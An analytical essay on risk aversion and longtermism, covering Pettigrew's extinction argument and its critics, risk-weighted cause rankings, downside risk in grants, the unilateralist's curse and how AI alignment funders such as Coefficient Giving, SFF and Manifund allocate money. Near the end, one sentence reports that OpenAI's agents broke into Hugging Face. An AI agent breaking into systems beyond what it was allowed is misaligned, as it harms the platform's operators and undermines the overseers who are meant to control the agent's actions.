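In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) used risk aversion to argue against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. Longtermists usually argue that reducing the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew accepted their view of what is good but replaced expected value with Buchak's theory. Human survival then looks like a gamble, because a long future could be full of misery.

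His model has four possible futures. He measured their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and assumed that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The last column shows the weight each future gets with r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
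| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity and has the opposite effect on these probabilities. In expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of extremely happy life. Saving a hundred young children for certain would add only about 7,000 years, at a lower level of happiness.

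Risk aversion reverses the ranking. A risk-neutral donor gives the happy future 100 times the weight of the miserable one, but this risk-averse donor gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one. Raising the probability of both futures by the same proportion therefore does more harm than good by this donor's standard. The Quiet End Foundation scores best, doing nothing comes second and the Happy Future Fund comes last. In this model the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4, well below the 2 used in most of the earlier examples.

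An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme. A donor with that exponent would value a 50% chance of saving 100 people about as much as saving 35 for certain.

Pettigrew then argued that the conclusion might apply even to donors who are not risk-averse. He imagined the leader of eight roped climbers having to choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent without consulting the others. Five of them would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thought the leader should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the preferences of the more cautious should count for more. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so anyone deciding on their behalf might have to be cautious.

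He did not want anyone to redirect their giving. He took no position on which premise to reject, and hoped the argument would make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

### Replies to Pettigrew

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) replies that a donor who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Turning a possible miserable future into a middling one is better than turning it into extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

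On Pettigrew's numbers, with r(p) = p^1.5, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation makes the miserable future less likely by about one in a trillion and scores about 9 million units. A donation that moved the same probability from misery to a middling future would score about 15 million, because it would not make the better futures any less likely.

Pettigrew anticipated part of this reply by letting both charities spend some of their money on improving the future if humanity survives. For a donor with a risk-aversion exponent of 1.5, a fairly small improvement was enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead, but more risk-averse donors needed much larger ones. Both options still changed the probability of extinction, though, and a donor who can fund work against misery on its own need not choose either.

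Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making a miserable future more likely. A peaceful end would require nearly everyone to agree to it, which won't happen. Any other route would involve violence or disaster, which could leave survivors in a much worse world. Pettigrew's model avoids the problem by assuming that the charity works peacefully.

Changing what counts as good has a limited effect. A defender of survival could argue that art and science make the happy future more valuable without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew calculated that with a risk-aversion exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice only if this makes the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable is not enough.

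There are separate objections to the claim that everyone should adopt other people's caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

Applying the claim to future people is harder still, because our choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child in their twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in their thirties, who would have a merely satisfying one. The earlier child would grow up risk-averse and the later one risk-seeking. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have made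 the other choice.

Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own standard, and then combining the results. But most people in Pettigrew's model exist in only some of the futures. We cannot sensibly say how good the whole gamble is for someone who may never exist, so the method cannot produce an answer.

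These objections don't refute Pettigrew's simpler claim that a personally risk-averse donor might rank extinction above survival. Tarsney's argument from an uncertain background can't easily refute it either, because in this model human survival largely determines how good the world is, rather than adding a small gain to an independent background.

Another example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh gives some reason to distrust risk-weighted expected utility itself at this scale. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias (worth 100 each), and otherwise both become dystopias (worth −100 each). With r(p) = p², this gamble is worse than two empty planets. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the gamble on the other planet too. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it might prevent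 more of what the theory counts as a bad gamble. Waiting scores lower because the chance of two empty planets adds a middle outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

Pettigrew's most useful lesson for an alignment funder is that catastrophes can differ greatly in how bad they are. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note, advanced AI might disempower humanity without wiping it out. A risk-averse funder who thinks such a future could be worse than extinction has reason to give extra weight to work that would prevent it. Pettigrew's argument gives no reason to prefer grants with more predictable results.

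### How risk aversion changes the ranking of causes

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy estimated how different kinds of risk aversion affect the value of actual causes. The report, from Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, considered donors averse to bad states of the world, to making no difference, or to ambiguous probabilities.

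She modelled two kinds of projects to reduce catastrophic risk. The bold kind does more good in expectation than the cautious kind, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each, she considered benefits that last 10,000 to 100,000 years and benefits that last only 100 to 1,000 years.

In the table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and each extra point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so it is best to compare scores within a column.

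| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to bad worlds | Averse to bad worlds and ambiguity | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Cautious, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Bold, shorter-lasting | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Cautious, shorter-lasting | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

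Aversion to bad worlds barely changes how the projects rank, and the long-lasting projects against catastrophe still rank highest. When Duffy adds strong aversion to ambiguity, the value of the bold projects falls below zero, but the value of the cautious ones does not. Under aversion to making no difference, all four projects have negative value.

That aversion can lead a donor to reject catastrophe projects even when it is not very strong. Suppose a donor can save ten people for certain or take a chance on saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor would gamble if the chance of success were above 1%. Duffy found that a donor who requires at least 3% would reject every catastrophe project in her model. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p² would require 10%.

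The scores are negative because the projects might backfire. Even a very risk-averse donor would give a score of at least zero to a project that could only help or do nothing. A donor who cares about their own record can therefore end up refusing almost everything. *Better difference-making views* points out that this could happen even if an action is no more likely than inaction to lead to a disaster.

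Suppose an action is certain to do one unit of good, but also has a 10% chance of setting off a storm that costs 10 units and a separate 10% chance of preventing one. On average, the world faces as many storms as before and is one unit better off. Yet a donor who applies r(p) = p² to the difference the action makes scores it at −0.8, and so does nothing.

Duffy's rankings are much less certain than the pattern behind them. Many of her inputs are guesses, and she ignores both diminishing returns and the option of diversifying. The bold project's score falls by two points if its benefits last for centuries instead of tens of thousands of years, and nobody knows which is more realistic. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, so it cannot test Pettigrew's argument. It does show that people who call themselves risk-averse may disagree about whether to fund work against catastrophe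 at all, depending on what they are averse to.

### Grants that can do harm

Alignment research can make a catastrophe more likely. A method for controlling AI systems may also make them more useful, which attracts investment and leaves less time to make them safe. If a test fails to detect dangerous behaviour, a company may release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a 5% chance of raising it by one point, and an 85% chance of doing nothing. Its expected effect is

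(0.10 × 1) − (0.05 × 1) = 0.05 points less risk

If the risk is 20%, the grant raises the chance of safety from 80% to 80.05%. The expected value already includes the possible harm, so subtracting more for "downside risk" would count it twice. The two-outcome result implies that a risk-averse funder should value this grant exactly as much as one certain to cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and more than one certain to cut it by 0.04.

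A funder that applies r(p) = p² to its own effect on the risk would reject the grant, because it scores −0.09. Rejecting it would protect the funder's record but make a catastrophe slightly more likely.

The possibility of harm does make mistakes more serious. The expected benefit would vanish if the chance of raising the risk were 10% instead of 5%, or if the harm were two points instead of one. Funders may well underestimate both the chance and the size of the harm, because applicants describe in detail the good their projects might do and have little reason to look for ways the projects could backfire. A funder that lowers its estimates of benefit to correct for optimism should therefore also raise its estimates of harm.

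Hits-based giving usually assumes that a failed grant achieves nothing, but a high failure rate is acceptable only if the failures are nearly harmless. Suppose one grant in ten cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the other nine do nothing, the average grant cuts the risk by 0.1 points. But if each of the nine raises it by more than a ninth of a point, the ten together do more harm than good.

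Coefficient Giving looks for projects whose worst plausible case is acceptable. This is a sensible prompt to look for harms that an applicant has not mentioned, but as a strict rule it could conflict with maximising expected value, since it might exclude a grant with large benefits and a tiny chance of serious harm. A strict rule could also exclude most alignment research, because almost any of it might conceivably make a catastrophe more likely.

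A grant that speeds up a dangerous technology harms other people, unlike one that is merely wasted, and later grants may be unable to undo the damage. This risk makes it more valuable to investigate first or start with a small version of the project, even for a risk-neutral funder.

### The unilateralist's curse

A field with many funders can support harmful projects even if each funder is usually right. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten turn it down is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the project has about a 65% chance of being funded. With one funder, the chance would be 10%.

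Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people share a goal and any one of them can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. The curse therefore leaves a funding decision to the most optimistic funder. This differs from the optimizer's curse, which leads a funder to pick the project it has most overrated.

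Their remedy is for each person to be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Each person should talk to the others if possible, and otherwise treat the fact that nobody else has acted as evidence against acting.

Other funders' decisions to decline a grant can be strong evidence against it. Suppose a grant is as likely to be good as harmful, and that each funder would approve a good grant 20% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. A funder that would approve the grant should be 67% confident that it is good. If the funder then learns that nine others independently considered the grant and declined it, its confidence should fall to 41%. If the others never saw the application, its confidence should stay at 67%.

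Funders could also agree that a grant needs more than one supporter. The next table uses the same figures.

| Supporters needed out of ten | Chance a harmful grant goes ahead | Chance a good grant goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 89% |
| 2 | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 7% | 32% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Requiring a majority would stop nearly every harmful grant, but also nearly every good one that most funders fail to appreciate. Karnofsky's advice not to wait for consensus makes sense when the worst likely result is wasted money. When a grant could make a catastrophe more likely, a second or third independent opinion may add enough protection to justify blocking some good projects. A funder could reserve the stricter rule for such grants and let its staff decide the rest.

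The protection from requiring more supporters depends on the funders forming their opinions independently. If all ten relied on the same adviser and made the same mistakes, a harmful grant would go ahead only 10% of the time under any of these rules. A funder that counted the other nine's agreement as nine further endorsements would then be badly overconfident.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-known disputed grant in the field is Open Philanthropy's 2017 award of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory with far less money than it has today. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which it hoped would influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and less from the work the money would pay for.

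Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Critics think the grant helped speed up the race to build powerful AI. It was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making its systems more capable. Even a grant restricted to safety could have freed other money for that work. Support from a funder known for its concern about AI risk may also have reassured researchers who would otherwise have hesitated to join OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success pushed competitors to move faster. If that left less time for alignment research, the grant may have made a catastrophe more likely.

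Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed, had rich backers who had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, and would probably have built similar systems without Open Philanthropy's money. In their view, Open Philanthropy spent a modest sum to gain a say in the decisions of a company that became extremely important. OpenAI's early safety researchers, including Amodei and Christiano, also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard alignment method.

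The grant was a larger share of the money OpenAI received than of the money pledged to it. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so any shortage without the grant might not have lasted long. The grant probably had little effect on the speed of AI development, though even a small effect could matter if the stakes are high enough.

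The benefits are just as hard to measure. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board seat therefore gave its holder less control than a funder might have expected in 2017. It is also unclear whether human feedback was a success, because it helped turn language models into the popular products that critics blame for the race.

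A defender and a critic of the grant could both be risk-neutral and still arrive at these two readings. The defender might give the grant a 10% chance of having cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 5% chance of having raised it by one, for an expected cut of 0.05 points. A critic who swapped the two probabilities would expect a rise of 0.05 points. Greater risk aversion would not bring them closer to agreement. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI in 2017, so it had more to gain from asking people with no stake in OpenAI to estimate those probabilities than from becoming more risk-averse.

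## How do alignment funders spread or concentrate their money?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spread its $30 million for OpenAI over three years. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, or about $30 million every eleven days. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

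### Who pays for the field

No official body adds up this spending. The table lists Coefficient Giving's own figures alongside rough estimates for other funders, drawn from their websites, announcements and job advertisements.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
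| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund and other small funders | 19 | 43 |
| **Total** | **505** | **1,793** |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's spending almost triples, but its share falls from about 70% to about 56% because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster.

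Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is uncertain, partly because Longview's figure is just double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, also spends only part of its money on alignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants and that the programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If a quarter of its $250 million went to model safety and the rest did not count, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. But Coefficient Giving's total also covers more than alignment research.

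The table counts some money twice. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new platform among the small funders, distributes money from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and SFF respectively. Removing such overlaps would raise Coefficient Giving's share by perhaps one percentage point. The table also leaves out most government money and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

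Several funders can also back the same grantee. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research organisation. Having several funders makes FAR.AI less dependent on any one of them, but it does not increase the number of approaches the field is trying.

### Why a dominant funder has to spread

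In arguing for choosing one charity, Landsburg assumed that a gift was too small to change the value of the next dollar. A $10,000 gift meets that condition because it adds less than a thousandth of 1% to the field's money. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion does not, because it brings the field's total to more than twice what everyone else supplies. How much this lowers the value of the next dollar depends on the curvature, and the right figure for alignment is unknown. The fall is about 26% with a curvature of 0.375, Open Philanthropy's old estimate for global health, and 56% with a curvature of 1.

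A large funder can allow for diminishing returns by setting a bar, the lowest marginal value it will accept, and funding each project until its marginal value falls to that bar. Suppose three projects start at 10, 8 and 6 units of good per extra $1 million, and each figure falls by 0.1 with every $1 million the project receives. With a bar of 5, the funder gives them $50 million, $30 million and $10 million. It makes three grants even though it places no value on variety. Coefficient Giving seems to work similarly, since it expects to keep refusing even good proposals to prioritise its most important bets.

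A funder of this size can also pay to start new projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists the funding as up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams with a strong record. The smaller grants let Coefficient Giving try many founders before it concentrates its money on a few. If some of them succeed, it will have more good uses for its money later.

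### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Resolution had existed only since June, and that the grant was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit. The grant equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

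The grant looks much smaller beside the donors' wealth. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of his and Tuna's foundation at about $10 billion more. Losing all $160 million would cost them less than 1% of that total. But a risk-neutral funder should care less about whether it can afford the loss than about what the money would have done elsewhere in the field. The grant is more than four times the budget of the British government's alignment fund.

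Coefficient Giving says that it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction in a team. Resolution's reason is that AI companies have far more capital than non-profits and are moving faster. It thinks the best AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, so it wants to spend heavily on computing power as well as on people. Saving staff time might be a third motive, though neither organization mentions it. Coefficient Giving's published grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, and finding 90 good grants of that size would probably take far more staff time than investigating Resolution.

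The grant, $52 million of which is conditional, funds several research areas, so Resolution can survive if one of them fails. Its leaders can also move researchers and computing power to a more promising area without applying for a new grant.

Funders cannot protect the portfolio from their own mistakes in the same way. Suppose an organisation has a 70% chance of functioning well. If it does, each of its research areas has an independent 20% chance of producing a solution, but if it doesn't, none of them has any chance.

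| Arrangement | Chance of at least one solution |
|---|---|
| Four areas in one organisation | 41% |
| Four areas in four separate organisations | 45% |
| Four areas in one organisation, with each area's chance raised to 25% by teamwork | 48% |

In this example, working together only has to raise each area's chance from 20% to about 23% to make up for the risk of relying on one organisation. The critical mass of researchers that Resolution argues for may well provide that increase.

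But the example assumes that the areas are independent once the organisation functions well. Resolution's areas may all depend on AI systems being able to speed up research reliably, or on superintelligence being near enough to justify the hurry. Separate organisations could share these assumptions too, though their founders would have more freedom to disagree. Resolution's grants to outside researchers may not add much independence, because its leaders will choose the recipients.

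Resolution's research areas also share a single funder at first, Coefficient Giving, so a change of mind there could threaten all of them at once. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works. Other donors can reasonably look elsewhere for now, because an extra dollar probably does less good at an organisation that has just received $160 million.

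### Competitions with many winners

Other funders make much smaller grants. The figures for Schmidt Sciences and SFF are estimates for 2025. The Alignment Project's average is an upper limit because some of its money may go to later rounds.

| Funder or programme | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Alignment Project, first round | 60 | at most $600,000 |
| SFF | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 |
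| Manifund's regrantors, April 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $14,000 |

The Alignment Project has £27 million, and OpenAI, one of its backers, says that a typical project gets between £50,000 and £1 million. That range largely determines how widely the money is spread before reviewers read any applications, since even grants of £1 million each would fund 27 projects. The reviewers choose which projects to support, but they could not have made a grant like the one to Resolution.

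UK AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and assessed them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the ability of each team. But the 60 winners come from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

UK AISI says it funds such a broad range of work because progress on alignment needs many disciplines. One winning project is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible, another applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, and a third tries to make the results of training easier to predict. On this view, the fields complement each other. OpenAI, by contrast, wants "uncorrelated" work outside the leading companies in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances.

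The two reasons support somewhat different portfolios. If the fields are complements, the Alignment Project should favour projects that can use one another's results. If the aim is to protect against a shared failure, it should favour projects that would still be useful if the leading methods failed, even if those projects had little to do with each other.

The Alignment Project may also have a political reason for making many grants. Its backers include governments, charities and competing AI companies, and each can more easily defend a list of 60 projects than a huge award to one team. OpenAI says its contribution does not affect which projects are selected and only lets the fund support more of those that reviewers have already approved.

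Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also divides a fixed sum among academic projects. Its AI safety programme, which it describes as support for foundational research, made 27 grants instead of three. The most likely reason is that a university laboratory may be able to use a few hundred thousand dollars to hire one or two researchers, but could struggle to spend several million quickly. The focus on foundational research does not by itself explain the number of grants.

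### Manifund's regrantors

Each Manifund regrantor can approve grants without persuading a committee, so how widely the money is spread depends on how many regrantors there are and how often they agree on what to fund.

Manifund's regrantors fairly often funded the same projects in the latest round. Manifund lists 14 regrantors who gave $2.0 million in 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, and eight projects received more than half of the money. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a venue for the AI safety community, received $135,000 from four.

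The five regrantors who funded Forethought may not have judged it independently. They all made their grants in the same month, one had asked Forethought to apply, and Manifund publishes its regrantors' decisions and reasons.

Regrantors often say that they are filling gaps. Two of Lightcone's supporters wrote that it has trouble getting money from the usual funders, and another regrantor backed a blogging fellowship because he thought other funders had overlooked it. Regrantors may be more likely to notice gaps close to their own work. Ethan Perez, for example, supported Forethought partly because it had influenced his safety research. Firsthand knowledge helps a regrantor recognise good work, but it may also keep money within a small circle of people. Manifund claims a 53-fold return on one grant, but that doesn't show which effect is larger.

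### How SFF combines different valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, combines independent judgements more formally, through the S-process. The blogger Zvi has taken part four times (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant whose next dollar would do the most good, according to their own curves.

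Suppose two evaluators have $3 million each. The table shows the value that each places on an organisation's first, second and third $1 million.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B | Organisation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Second evaluator | 9, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 8, 6, 3 |

If they take turns giving $1 million, the first evaluator supports A, then B, then A again. The second gives to C all three times, because the first has already funded the part of A that the second values most. A receives $2 million, B $1 million and C $3 million. If the evaluators had spent their budgets without seeing each other's choices, A would have received $3 million. Neither evaluator values A's third $1 million at more than 2, while the second values C's third $1 million at 3. If they gave smaller amounts each turn, they would share the cost of A.

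How widely the money spreads depends on the shape of the curves. An evaluator who thinks an organisation's second $1 million would do almost as much good as its first will concentrate money on fewer organisations, while one who draws steeply falling curves will make many smaller grants.

The S-process also lets one enthusiastic evaluator have a large effect. If SFF averaged the two evaluators' values and funded the best uses, each organisation would get $2 million. Under the S-process, C gets $3 million even though the first evaluator thinks little of it. This suits a funder looking for hits that most people miss, provided the enthusiastic evaluators have good judgement. In Wang's study of rejected papers, though, having a single very enthusiastic reviewer did not predict later success.

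Zvi thinks the method is imperfect but good enough for people to give honest valuations, since any manipulation would be in plain view. Honest curves can still be poor guesses, though, and Zvi (2025) said in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He had spent well beyond the required hours on SFF applications in two different years and still could not seriously investigate all the promising ones. Some of SFF's spread may therefore come from hurried assumptions about how fast the value of extra money falls.

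Lightcone Commons now offers the S-process to any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year. Donors can choose whose valuations to follow or bring their own evaluators. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, with recommendations planned for late October 2026. It charges a 3% fee and pays evaluators 2% of the money that goes through them. This payment gives evaluators some reason to spend time on the work, but it also rewards them for attracting larger budgets.

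### Fast approvals and too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. This can make a large grant the best choice even when small ones do more good per dollar. Suppose a $40 million grant takes 200 hours to investigate and does 100 units of good, while a $2 million grant takes 50 hours and does 10 units. The small grant does twice as much good per dollar. But a team with 1,000 hours could make five large grants and do 500 units of good, or make twenty small ones and do 200. If it has $200 million and no better use for the money, it should make the large grants.

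The money left over from small grants still has value, because the funder could spend it later. But Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. It also expects many new donors, and wants to build organisations that can use those donors' money well.

Much of its growth has gone to groups it already knows. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its stated reason is that the strongest grantees should be able to attempt more. Familiar grantees also take less time to assess, so a funder short of staff could favour them over better newcomers. Project Tailwind may offset some of this bias.

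Coefficient Giving has also sped up its approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It agreed to give $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. That approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The Resolution grant, which was 16 times as large, took six weeks.

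This is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2016. Coefficient Giving's stated reasons are speed and leaving decisions to those with the most context. The drawback is that fewer people can notice a mistake. If each approver independently caught 90% of an investigator's mistakes, adding a second would cut the share that got through from 10% to 1%. In practice, the second approver would catch fewer because they would read much of the same material. The extra check would matter most for grants that could do harm, where one funder acting alone is most dangerous.

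### Planning for different timelines

Coefficient Giving also divides its staff by when they expect transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to reshape society. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team that asks what to do if such AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams work on particular themes and, in Coefficient Giving's words, "hedge across different possible timelines".

A risk-neutral funder can have good reason to favor projects that pay off quickly, even if transformative AI will probably not arrive soon. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it does. A fast project does 10 units of good if AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives later, so its expected value is 4.4 units. A slow project does no good if AI arrives soon and 6 units if it arrives later, so its expected value is slightly lower, at 4.2 units.

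The difference grows if many new donors are about to arrive. They could fund the slow project later, so paying for it now might add only half as much, reducing its expected value to 2.1 units. But nobody could fund the fast project after transformative AI had arrived. Money available now should therefore favour short timelines more than the probabilities alone suggest. The separate team may also be a way to keep unusual plans from losing out to ordinary ones within each theme, although Coefficient Giving does not give this as its reason.

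### Money from AI companies

The expected new donors' wealth comes from the same industry, AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Alexander Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Zvi's *AI #195*, written for 19 November 2026, gives that day as the date of Anthropic's share sale. It will take longer to learn how much its shareholders give away, and how much of that goes to alignment.

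Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tuna and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and have since moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they moved it partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

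Funding that rises with AI share prices will be most plentiful when AI companies are growing fastest, which may be when alignment research is most urgent. But share prices can fall while the technology keeps advancing. A research group with five funders could then lose most of its income at once if all five had made their money from AI.
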